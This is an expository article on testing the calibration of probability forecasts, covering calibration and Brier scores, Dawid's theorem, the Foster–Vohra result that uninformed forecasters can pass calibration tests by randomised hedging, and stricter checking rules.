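# Testing the calibration of forecasts when the forecaster knows the test

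## What does a calibration test check?

A probability forecast, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance of a recession next year, states how likely an event is. Weather services, central banks, epidemiologists and election analysts publish such forecasts, and many machine-learning systems attach a probability to each of their predictions. A single outcome almost never refutes a forecast. If the forecast was 25% and it rained, that doesn't show the forecaster was wrong, since it should rain on one such day in four. Checking forecasts therefore requires a long record, and the usual check is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events given a probability of 30% happened, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster used.

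The statistician Philip Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), described calibration with a graph that plots each stated probability against the proportion of events given that probability that occurred. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, and Dawid noted that experienced weather forecasters come close to it. Political pundits do much worse. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tally of ten-year forecasts from 1985 to 2005, quoted in Foster and Vohra's *Calibration* (2011), optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

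A gap that wide counts against a forecaster whatever their motives. A narrow gap is harder to interpret, because the forecaster may understand the weather or may only understand how the test is scored and choose numbers that will pass. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the literature on this problem, known as "strategic hypothesis testing". It began with the surprising discovery that a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the events can often pass.

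### The setting

A calibration test involves a forecaster, a tester and an outcome process. In each round the forecaster states a probability that an event will occur. Everyone then sees the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Before the next round the forecaster may study every earlier forecast and outcome. After many rounds the tester applies a rule to the whole record and passes or fails the forecaster.

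The outcome process is the probability law that generates the outcomes. It determines the chance of rain on the next day, given any history of wet and dry days. An informed forecaster knows this law. An uninformed forecaster knows only the test and the outcomes so far.

### Ten days of rain

To turn the graph into a number, group the rounds by forecast. Let *t* be the number of rounds, *n(p)* the number in which the forecaster said *p*, and *f(p)* the fraction of those in which the event happened. The calibration score that Foster and Vohra use is the squared gap between frequency and forecast, weighted by use:

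calibration score = Σ (*n(p)*/*t*) × (*f(p)* − *p*)²

Expected calibration error (ECE), the more common measure in machine learning, takes the plain gap instead of its square:

ECE = Σ (*n(p)*/*t*) × |*f(p)* − *p*|

Suppose a forecaster says 20% on five days and 70% on five others, with this result:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Frequency | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
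| 70% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Each forecast accounts for half the days, so the calibration score is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.025. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, an average gap of 15 percentage points between the forecast and the observed frequency.

Ten days are too few to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. If the true chance of rain was 20% on each of the first five days, independently, two or more of them would be wet about 26% of the time. If the true chance was 70%, four or more days out of five would be wet more than half the time. A test that required a score of zero would fail nearly every honest forecaster, so any usable test needs a tolerance and enough rounds for luck to average out.

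Both measures also depend on forecasts repeating. If the forecast is 60% on each of ten days and six of them are wet, the ECE is zero. If the forecast is instead 60.001% on the wet days and 59.999% on the dry ones, the single group splits into six days with a rain frequency of 1 and four with a rain frequency of 0. The ECE jumps to about 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, although no reader of the forecasts would notice a change. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) lists robustness to such tiny changes, which ECE lacks, among the properties a good measure should have. In practice the tester restricts forecasts to a fixed grid, such as multiples of 10%, or sorts them into bins. Foster and Vohra regard the grid as a mild restriction, since many weather forecasters round to one decimal place anyway.

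### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose it rains every second day, so the outcomes run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Foster and Vohra compare several forecasts of these outcomes. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, because it rains on half of those days. A forecaster who says 0% before each dry day and 100% before each wet one is also calibrated. A forecaster who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet one is miscalibrated by 0.1 each time, because it never rains on the 10% days and always rains on the 90% days. Yet a reader could use this miscalibrated forecast to decide which days to carry an umbrella, which the constant 50% forecast doesn't allow.

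As Gopalan and Hu point out, a forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who states the true probability in every case. They differ in discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen wet day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, with ties counting half. The constant 50% forecast has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing. The 10%/90% forecaster has an AUROC of 1, and would still have 1 if those forecasts were 49% and 51%, because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. In the ten-day record above, AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

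One score contains both qualities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with lower values better. Within a group of rounds that share forecast *p* and frequency *f*, the average squared difference works out as

(*f* − *p*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

Averaged over all groups, the first part is exactly the calibration score. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) uses the name refinement for the second part, which shrinks as the group frequencies move towards 0 or 1. Writing *b* for the base rate, one can split refinement again, into *b*(1 − *b*) minus the weighted average of (*f* − *b*)². The result is the decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, and for which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation:

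Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is another name for the calibration score. The name is confusing because a high value means poor calibration. Resolution measures how far each group's frequency is from the base rate, averaged over the groups. Uncertainty, *b*(1 − *b*), depends only on the outcomes, so the forecaster cannot affect it.

| Record | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
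|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days of rain | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.225 |
| Alternating, always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alternating, 0% and 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Alternating, 10% and 90% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Alternating, always 70% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

A calibration test uses only the reliability column. It is useful for detecting the forecaster who says 70% every day, but it ranks the forecaster who always says 50% above the 10%/90% forecaster, whose Brier score is 25 times better.

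Siegert's derivation also shows why a reader can correct poor reliability but not a lack of resolution. The reliability term equals how much the Brier score would fall if we replaced each forecast with the frequency observed in its group. For the 10%/90% forecaster, this means reading 10% as 0% and 90% as 100%, which makes the forecasts perfect. Relabelling a constant 50% forecast this way doesn't help, because it holds no information to recover. For the same reason, *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls forecasts "useful" only if their resolution exceeds their reliability term, which is the condition for beating a constant forecast at the base rate. The ten-day record narrowly meets this condition, with a resolution of 0.04 and a reliability term of 0.025.

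People's calibration can improve while their discrimination hardly changes. In an experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells, practised with an AI classifier that was right about 94% of the time, and then judged new images alone. In the group that practised with the classifier's original, rather cautious probabilities, the reliability term fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Resolution rose by only 0.010, from 0.058, and that rise was not credibly larger than in the groups that saw more confident probabilities or yes-or-no answers. The group mainly learned to give fewer extreme probabilities. A calibration test would have shown clear progress, though these people were scarcely better than the other groups at telling cancerous cells from non-cancerous ones.

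### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which matters whenever the forecaster has something to gain. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* can never lower the expected penalty by reporting something else, and strictly proper if every other report raises it. They credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

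For the Brier score the proof takes one line. A forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is smallest at *p* = *q*. With a belief of 30%, the honest report costs 0.21 on average and a report of 50% costs 0.25. The other standard example is the log score, or log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It too is strictly proper, and it is unforgiving: anyone who says 0% and sees the event happen pays an infinite penalty.

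A proper score rewards discrimination as well as calibration, but it is hard to choose a pass mark for one. If each day's rain is an independent fair coin toss, a forecaster who knows this and says 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, and nobody can do better. On the alternating sequence, a forecaster who always says 50% also scores 0.25, but has missed an obvious pattern. Foster and Vohra point out that, with the log score, the tester must already know how unpredictable the outcome process is to know what score a competent forecaster should reach. A calibration test doesn't require this knowledge, because its target is a gap of zero whatever the process.

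### Dawid's theorem

That target is fair because a forecaster who reports the true probabilities will reach it. The result, which goes back to Dawid's 1982 paper, applies to any set of rounds chosen by a rule that decides on each round before its outcome is known, such as "all days on which the forecast is close to 30%". If the set grows without end, the gap between its average forecast and the observed frequency shrinks to zero with probability one.

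The argument uses the surprise in each round, which is the outcome minus the forecast. When the forecast is the true probability given everything that has happened so far, the surprise averages zero, whatever came before. The running total of surprises is then a martingale, a quantity with no predictable drift. Each surprise has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of *n* of them typically lies within 1/(2√*n*) of zero, which is 5 percentage points after 100 rounds and half a point after 10,000. This shows only that the average is likely to be small at any given time. To show that it converges to zero, Dawid divides the *n*-th selected surprise by *n* and adds up the results. The expected square of this sum never exceeds π²/24, so the sum converges, and a standard lemma then implies that the average surprise does converge to zero.

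The argument requires feedback, but the days need not be independent or alike. Suppose one coin toss on 1 January decides whether the next hundred days will be all wet or all dry. A forecaster who must state all hundred probabilities in advance should say 50% for each day, but the frequency of wet days will be either 0% or 100%. With daily feedback, the forecaster says 50% for the first day and is certain from then on. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) give the general conditions in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. With feedback on all previous events, a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability always expects to be calibrated. Without feedback, if the forecaster regards the events as interchangeable, this holds only if the forecaster also regards them as independent.

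Dawid's theorem implies that a forecaster with consistent beliefs must give zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run. He found this disturbing, since no realistic forecaster is so sure. In the literature on testing, the true outcome process replaces the forecaster's beliefs. The theorem then guarantees that an expert who predicts according to the true law passes the calibration test with probability one, as Pomatto states in *Calibration and Approachability*.

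### Two ways for the tester to go wrong

The tester can fail an informed forecaster, which statisticians call a type I error, or pass an uninformed one, a type II error. It is trivial to avoid only one of these errors. For example, a tester who passes everybody never fails an informed forecaster. Foster and Vohra say that a test passes the truth with probability 1 − ε if, for every possible outcome process, a forecaster who reports that process's true probabilities passes with at least that probability. A calibration test can meet this condition because of Dawid's theorem, given enough rounds and a sensible tolerance. For instance, if a forecast has been made 400 times, a gap of ten percentage points between the forecast and the observed frequency is at least four standard deviations from what an informed forecaster should expect.

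The phrase "every possible outcome process" matters because the tester does not know the process and assumes nothing about it. It may be a series of coin tosses, a seasonal cycle, a fixed pattern such as 0, 1, 0, 1, or a law under which tomorrow's outcome depends on the entire past. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) compares this setting with an ordinary goodness-of-fit test, in which a statistician checks whether data could plausibly have come from one given process. In a calibration test, the forecaster instead supplies the process, and may have chosen it only because it is likely to pass. The tester also cannot dismiss any forecasts as absurd in advance, because every sequence of forecasts is exactly right under some process.

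A forecaster who knows the test has seen it before making any forecasts. In *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021), for example, the tester commits to a test, the forecaster then makes a prediction, and the outcomes follow. In a calibration test, the forecaster therefore knows the grid of allowed forecasts, the tolerance and the number of rounds, and can work out before each forecast how rain or no rain would change the score. The forecaster may also choose forecasts at random, with whatever probabilities seem best, but learns each outcome only after making the forecast for it.

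A type II error is harder to define, because an uninformed forecaster might pass by luck on some sequences and fail on others. The literature therefore uses a demanding standard, under which a test is manipulable if an uninformed forecaster can choose forecasts in a way that passes with high probability on every possible sequence of outcomes, where the probability comes only from the forecaster's own random choices. Saying 50% every day does not meet this standard, because it passes on the alternating sequence but fails if the weather turns permanently dry.

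## How can a forecaster who knows nothing be calibrated?

A forecaster who says 50% every day could do better by learning from the record, for instance by forecasting the past month's rain frequency. This works in a long dry spell but fails on some other sequences. Every method that computes its forecasts from past data without randomness also fails on some sequence.

To see why, suppose an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the weather. The opponent makes it rain if the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so it rains after every forecast of 30% and stays dry after every forecast of 80%. Each forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points, and the misses never cancel, because all days with the same forecast have the same weather. The ECE is therefore at least 0.5, no matter how many days are forecast. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without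 randomization*, trace this argument to separate 1985 papers by David Oakes and Philip Dawid.

The opponent can choose all the outcomes before the first forecast. Anyone who knows the method can work out its first forecast, write down the outcome that spoils it, work out the second forecast given that outcome, and so on. This method will fail on the resulting list of wet and dry days.

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, used random weather instead. After a forecast of up to 50%, the chance of rain is the forecast plus 50 percentage points. After a higher forecast, it is 100% minus the forecast. A forecast of 30% leads to an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 70% to a 30% chance. No forecast equals the chance of rain that follows it, so for any forecast that the forecaster keeps using, the long-run frequency of rain differs from the forecast. Oakes was answering a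 question Dawid had left open in 1982, whether a forecaster with consistent beliefs could be calibrated on every sequence, and not merely with probability one according to those beliefs. Dawid had also observed that a forecaster who shifts new forecasts to make up for past miscalibration no longer has consistent beliefs. An uninformed forecaster has no such beliefs to keep consistent, and can pass a calibration test by making these shifts and choosing forecasts partly at random.

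### The Foster–Vohra theorem

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may choose forecasts at random can beat the opponent. Some randomised strategies make the calibration score as small as one likes, with probability as close to one as one likes, on every sequence of outcomes. The opponent may know the strategy and use all earlier forecasts and outcomes to choose the weather, but must not see the forecast just drawn.

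According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper reporting the result without review because the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the technical report. In 1995, during a lecture by Foster in Jerusalem, Hart had supplied a short proof using the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928.

A children's game illustrates the minimax theorem. Ann and Bob each show heads or tails, and Ann wins if the coins match. If Ann knew Bob's probabilities, she could win at least half the time, whatever they were, by showing his more likely side. For example, if he showed heads 70% of the time, she would show heads and win 70% of the time. By the minimax theorem, she therefore has a single strategy that wins at least half the time whatever Bob does, even if she knows nothing about him, and in this game that strategy is to toss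 her coin.

A mixed strategy is a random choice among definite plans of play. Suppose a player who hears the opponent's mixed strategy in advance can always find a reply that achieves a given average result. If both sides have finitely many plans, the player also has a single mixed strategy that achieves at least that average against every opponent. Hart points out that "for every opponent there is a good reply" does not normally imply "there is one reply that is good against every opponent". The implication can fail if the players have infinitely many plans or may not randomise.

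### The minimax proof

The forecaster plays a game against an opponent over a fixed number of rounds, *T*, and may use only *N* evenly spaced forecasts. With *N* = 10, Hart's grid is 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. In each round, the opponent chooses rain or no rain while the forecaster chooses a grid value, and neither sees the other's choice until both have chosen. The forecaster's penalty at the end is the ECE. The game is finite but large. Over ten rounds, there are 1,023 possible weather histories after which a forecast is due, so a forecaster with ten grid values has 10 to the power 1,023 definite plans.

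**The reply to a known strategy.** Now suppose the opponent must announce a mixed strategy first. The forecaster can then use it to calculate each day's chance of rain, given everything that has happened so far. The forecast is this chance rounded to the nearest grid value, such as 65% when the chance is 62%.

Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2*N*), or 5 points on this grid. The rest of the error is luck. By the argument behind Dawid's theorem, the surprises on *n* days with the same forecast typically add up to no more than ½√*n*. Added up over the *N* grid values, this luck is greatest when the forecaster uses all of them equally often, *T*/*N* times each. The sum is then ½√(*NT*), and dividing by *T* gives an average per round:

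expected ECE ≤ 1/(2*N*) + ½√(*N*/*T*)

If *T* is at least *N*³, the second term is also at most 1/(2*N*), and the expected ECE is at most 1/*N*.

For each mixed strategy of the opponent, the forecaster has a reply with an expected ECE of at most 1/*N*. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster therefore has a single mixed strategy that achieves this bound against every opponent, including one who fixes any sequence of outcomes in advance. The forecaster can use this strategy without being told anything in advance or knowing anything about the outcome process.

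The proof uses almost nothing about calibration except that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities does well on it. This is why Sandroni could later extend the argument to every finite test that such a forecaster passes.

With *N* = 10, the expected ECE is guaranteed to be at most 10 points after 1,000 rounds, or after 760 rounds with Hart's sharper estimate of the luck term. With *N* = 100, it is guaranteed to be at most 1 point after a million rounds. The ECE can then exceed 10 points at most a tenth of the time, since otherwise its average would be above 1 point. The uninformed forecaster therefore passes a test with a tolerance of 10 points at least 90% of the time, on every sequence, so the test is manipulable.

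### An explicit strategy

Hart's proof shows that a strategy exists but doesn't specify what to forecast tomorrow. In 1999, Dean Foster published an explicit method that randomises between two nearby forecasts. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simpler version that anyone could carry out with a notebook and a random-number generator.

The forecaster uses the grid 0%, 10%, 20%, up to 100%, and keeps a separate record for each value. The error of a value is the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster stated that value, minus the value itself. A positive error means a surplus of rain on those days, and a negative error means a shortage. If some value has an error of exactly zero, the forecaster states that value. An unused value counts as zero error, so the forecaster begins by trying each value once.

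Otherwise the forecaster looks for two neighbouring values, the lower with a surplus and the upper with a shortage. Such a pair always exists. It can't rain less than 0% of the time or more than 100%, so any error at 0% is a surplus and any error at 100% is a shortage. Somewhere between them, a value with a surplus must be followed by one with a shortage. The forecaster chooses between these two neighbours at random, favouring the one with the smaller error. If the errors are *e*₁ > 0 at the lower value and *e*₂ < 0 at the upper, the forecaster states the lower value with probability |*e*₂| / (|*e*₁| + |*e*₂|).

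Suppose it rained on 6 of the 10 days when the forecaster said 40%, and on 4 of the 10 days when the forecaster said 50%. The errors are +20 and −10 points. To balance these errors, the forecaster next says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain would worsen the record at 40% but improve the one at 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. The opponent has to choose the weather without knowing which forecast the forecaster will give.

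The next table gives the calibration score over these days once the new day is included. Before the new day, the score is 0.025.

| Weather | If the forecast was 40% | If the forecast was 50% | Average over the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.0340 | 0.0201 | 0.0248 |
| Dry | 0.0158 | 0.0288 | 0.0245 |

An opponent who knew the forecast could raise the score to 0.0340 or 0.0288. Without that knowledge, either choice lowers the score slightly on average.

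Here is how the next few days might go. Each row gives the two records before the day's forecast, with their errors in points.

| Day | Rain at 40% | Rain at 50% | Chance of saying 40% | Forecast drawn | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 10 (+20.0) | 4 of 10 (−10.0) | 33% | 50% | dry |
| 2 | 6 of 10 (+20.0) | 4 of 11 (−13.6) | 41% | 40% | dry |
| 3 | 6 of 11 (+14.5) | 4 of 11 (−13.6) | 48% | 50% | rain |
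| 4 | 6 of 11 (+14.5) | 5 of 12 (−8.3) | 36% | 50% | rain |
| 5 | 6 of 11 (+14.5) | 6 of 13 (−3.8) | 21% | 50% | rain |
| 6 | 6 of 11 (+14.5) | 7 of 14 (0) | 0% | 50% | |

The forecaster is unlucky on day 1, because the dry day is added to the 50% record, which was already short of rain, so the forecaster then says 40% more often. By day 6 the 50% record is exact, and the forecaster says 50% without drawing. If day 6 is dry, the 50% record falls short again and the forecaster goes back to drawing between 40% and 50%. If it rains, the 50% record has too much rain, and the forecaster moves up the grid to the next pair of neighbours with opposite errors. During a long wet spell, the forecasts climb towards 100% in this way.

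### Why hedging works

The calculation behind the strategy is short. Write *a* for the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry), *c*₁ and *c*₂ for the two neighbouring forecasts, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ for the probabilities of stating them. A new day harms a record when its surprise, *a* − *c*, has the same sign as the record's existing error *e*, so the product *e*(*a* − *c*) measures the harm. Its average over the forecaster's draw is

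*w*₁*e*₁(*a* − *c*₁) + *w*₂*e*₂(*a* − *c*₂)

The forecaster has chosen the probabilities so that *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ = 0. The terms containing *a* then cancel, leaving *w*₁*e*₁(*c*₂ − *c*₁). On day 1 this is 1/3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 0.007, whether it rains or not. The opponent's choice doesn't affect the average harm, which is small because the two forecasts are close together.

A small harm every day might still add up, but a larger error also has more room to shrink. To weigh the two effects, take the calibration score multiplied by the number of rounds. When a new day enters a record, this total changes by

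2*e*(*a* − *c*) − *e*² + a remainder

On a grid with steps of 1/*N*, the first term averages |*e*|/*N* over the draw, and |*e*|/*N* − *e*² is at most 1/(4*N*²) for any error *e*. The remainders shrink as the records lengthen, and their sum grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The expected calibration score is therefore at most 1/(4*N*²) in the long run, so the expected ECE is at most 1/(2*N*), or 5 points on the 10% grid. No strategy can guarantee less on this grid, because if the chance of rain is 5% every day, independently, the closest allowed forecasts, 0% and 10%, are both 5 points off.

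The forecaster uses each new forecast to repair the record of old ones, not to predict tomorrow's weather, so Foster and Hart call this procedure "backcasting". They suggest that, because hedging is so easy for yes-or-no events, we should not be very surprised that well-known election and sports forecasters are well calibrated. They do not claim that these forecasters hedge on purpose, but they propose checking whether new errors tend to offset old ones, which would be a sign of hedging.

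### What the forecaster needs

The forecaster must keep the draw hidden until it can no longer affect the outcome. If the opponent sees the draw on day 1 above, the opponent can make it rain after 40% and keep it dry after 50%, so the record for whichever forecast was drawn gets worse. Oakes and Dawid's argument then applies again. Unlike clouds, people react to forecasts. If depositors read a forecast of a bank run before deciding whether to withdraw their money, the outcome may depend on the number drawn, and the guarantee no longer applies.

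Gupta and Ramdas found a way around this by changing the scoring. The forecaster announces two nearby values, such as 40% and 50%, and the tester judges each day by the value closer to the outcome. A wet day then counts for the 50% record and a dry day for the 40% record. Since the 50% record had too little rain and the 40% record too much, either outcome counteracts the existing error. The forecaster needs no randomness and can announce both numbers openly. Although "between 40% and 50%" sounds hardly different from "45%", allowing the forecaster this small range is enough to avoid the negative result of 1985.

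The uninformed forecaster needs feedback as much as the informed one does. If the forecaster must state all the probabilities in advance and their average is *m*, the ECE is 1 − *m* when every day is wet and *m* when every day is dry. At least one of these is 0.5 or more. Choosing the probabilities at random does not help, because the same argument applies to the average of *m* over the random draws.

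The strategy also needs many rounds to guarantee good calibration. After 50 rounds, even with the best choice of grid, Hart's bound guarantees only that the expected ECE is at most about 26 points. A short test gives the tester only limited protection, however, because it also needs a wide tolerance to be fair to informed forecasters.

### How fast can the error shrink?

Researchers usually state the speed in terms of the total error, which is the ECE multiplied by the number of rounds *T*. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) explains the classical rate as a compromise over how fine the grid should be. With *m* grid values, rounding contributes a total error of about *T*/*m*, and keeping *m* records in balance contributes about √(*mT*). A finer grid reduces the first error and increases the second. The two are equal when *m* is about *T*^(1/3),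 and the total error is then of order *T*^(2/3). For a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, this means a grid of 100 values and a total error of 10,000, or 1 percentage point per round.

For more than twenty years nobody knew whether a forecaster could guarantee a total error of lower order than *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds. If the outcomes are independent tosses of a fair coin, every forecaster has a total error of order √*T*, or about 1,000 in a million rounds. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised this lower bound to *T*^0.528 in 2021. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues then improved both bounds in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024).

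A forecaster can often correct a past error. Suppose it has rained on more than 60% of the days when the forecast was 60%, and tomorrow's chance of rain is 30%. Forecasting 60% anyway will probably add a dry day to that record and so reduce its surplus of rain. The forecaster can reduce a surplus this way at any forecast value above the current chance of rain, and a shortage at any value below it.

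Dagan and colleagues study these repairs through a game on a row of empty cells, adapted from one by Qiao and Valiant. In each round, the first player points to an empty cell. The second player writes a plus or a minus in it, and may erase any minuses to its left and any pluses to its right. The first player tries to maximize the number of signs left at the end, and the second tries to minimize it. A plus stands for a surplus and a minus for a shortage, so the remaining signs correspond to errors the forecaster never repaired. Dagan and colleagues showed that after *n* rounds on *n* cells, the second player can hold the number of signs to order *n*^(1−ε), for some small positive ε. It follows that a forecaster can keep the total error below the order of *T*^(2/3), again by a small power. They also constructed outcome sequences that force a total error of order *T*^0.54389, even when the opponent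 must fix the sequence without seeing any forecasts.

The 2024 proof used the minimax theorem, as Hart's does, so it did not provide a practical algorithm. In 2026, Zhang supplied an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as *T*^3.5, which is efficient in theory but slow for a million rounds. In October of that year, *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. The best possible exponent therefore lies between 0.544 and 0.663. At a million rounds, again ignoring constant factors, these exponents correspond to average errors of about 0.18 and 0.95 percentage points.

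The remaining gap matters more to theorists than to testers, because a tester normally fixes a grid and a tolerance in advance, and the forecaster only has to bring the error down to that tolerance. Gupta and Ramdas showed that with a tolerance of half a grid step, the expected excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, and no strategy improves on this rate against every opponent. When the tester accepts two nearby forecasts, the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*.

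### Smooth calibration

The opponent of 1985 relied on a sharp boundary, since a forecast of 49.9% brought rain and a forecast of 50.1% brought a dry day. Smooth calibration removes this boundary, and with it the sensitivity of ECE to tiny changes, by judging nearby forecasts together. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, define the smooth calibration error as

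the largest value of Σ *f*(*p*)(*x* − *p*)

where the sum runs over all rounds, *p* is the forecast and *x* is the outcome. The function *f* gives each round a weight between −1 and 1 that depends only on the forecast. It may be any function whose value changes by no more than the forecast does, so the weights of 49.9% and 50.1% can differ by at most 0.002.

Suppose that a forecaster alternates between 49.9% and 50.1% and the opponent applies the 1985 rule, so that it rains on the 49.9% days and stays dry on the others. The ECE is 0.501, which is very poor. In the smooth error, each wet day adds 0.501 times the weight of 49.9%, and each dry day subtracts 0.501 times the weight of 50.1%. These weights are nearly equal, so the contributions almost cancel and the smooth error is about 0.0005 per round. This low error seems right, because the forecaster in effect said 50% every day and it rained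 on half of the days.

The forecaster no longer needs to randomise under smooth calibration. On the grid, the error could jump from a surplus at 40% to a shortage at 50% without ever being zero, so the forecaster chose randomly between the two. Foster and Hart let each forecast count partly towards several neighbouring records, in shares that change gradually with the forecast. This makes the combined error a continuous curve from 0% to 100%. If the curve crosses zero, the forecaster states the probability where it crosses. If the error is a surplus everywhere, the forecaster says 100%, because no outcome can then add to the surplus, and if it is a shortage everywhere, the forecaster says 0%. The past record completely determines the forecast, so announcing it early reveals no new information. The forecaster can therefore stay smoothly calibrated even when the outcome depends on the forecast.

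Deterministic strategies of this kind can also approach calibration quickly. Ji and Gu cite an algorithm published in 2025 that bounds the calibration distance, the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. This distance is at most 2√*T* + 1 on every sequence of *T* outcomes, so after 10,000 rounds it is at most 201, an average change of about 2 percentage points per forecast.

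Fair coin tosses show that nobody can beat √*T* for ECE, but they don't show this for the smooth error. A forecaster can offset an excess of wet days by shading later forecasts slightly upwards, which adds very little to the smooth error, so the smooth error against coin tosses grows only as a power of the logarithm of *T*. In November 2026, Ji and Gu settled whether a forecaster can always beat √*T* on smooth error, using an opponent against whom shading adds more error. When there has been more rain than the forecasts implied, this opponent raises the chance of rain above 50%. A forecaster who shades upwards must then go higher still, so the forecasts above 50% are systematically too high. After too little rain, the opponent lowers the chance below 50%, and shading downwards makes the forecasts below 50% systematically too low. The forecaster has to accept either the accumulated imbalance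 or these systematic errors, and the expected smooth error is at least 9/155 (about 0.06) times √*T*. The order √*T* is therefore the best possible.

Smooth calibration is robust in this way, but it is a weaker requirement than calibration on a fine grid. An uninformed forecaster can meet it faster, without randomizing, and while announcing every forecast in advance.

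## Can a stricter test expose the uninformed forecaster?

A tester can respond to these strategies by checking more than overall calibration. If the outcomes run 0, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means rain and 0 means dry, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated over all days but not over the even-numbered days, when it always rains. Foster and Vohra show that this extra check is not enough. Suppose the weather alternates between two dry days and two wet days, so the outcomes run 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. It rains on half of the odd days and half of the even ones, so the constant 50% forecast passes both checks. But it always rains after two dry days, and to notice this the tester must separately check the days that follow two dry days.

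### Checking rules

A checking rule determines before each day whether that day will count, based on the record so far. It might count even-numbered days, prime-numbered days, or days after rain. The tester compares the average forecast on the counted days with the fraction of those days on which it rained. By Dawid's theorem, an informed forecaster passes any such check in the long run with probability one.

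The simplest rule counts every day, so it checks only whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show how to pass this check without knowing anything about the weather. The forecaster says 100% whenever it has rained more often than the forecasts implied, 0% whenever it has rained less often, and 50% when the forecasts and the rain match. After a forecast of 100%, a wet day adds nothing to the surplus of rain and a dry day reduces it, so the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain shrinks towards zero.

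Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, extended this idea to any countable list of rules, meaning any list whose entries one can number first, second, third and so on, even if it never ends. Such a list can include every rule that a computer program could apply. The forecaster gives each rule a positive weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and tracks the average surprise on the days each rule has counted. Before each new day, the forecaster takes the rules that will count it and adds up

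weight × average surprise / (days counted so far + 1)

When there are only two outcomes, Lehrer's method is to forecast 100% if this sum is positive and 0% if it is negative. The division gives less influence to rules with long records, because one more day changes their averages less.

Suppose the tester uses three rules, the forecaster weights them equally, and all three will count day 20:

| Days the rule counts | Counted so far | Wet days beyond those forecast | Average surprise | Surprise / (days + 1) |
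|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | +2 | +0.105 | +0.005 |
| Even-numbered | 9 | −2 | −0.222 | −0.022 |
| After a wet day | 11 | +1 | +0.091 | +0.008 |

The last column adds up to about −0.009, so the forecaster says 0%. If it then rains, the record for even-numbered days moves closer to balance, the other two get slightly worse, and the sum of the squared average surprises falls from 0.069 to 0.060. If it stays dry, nothing is added to any record, so each average shrinks and the sum falls to 0.057. Lehrer proved that the average surprise shrinks to zero for every rule that keeps counting days, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

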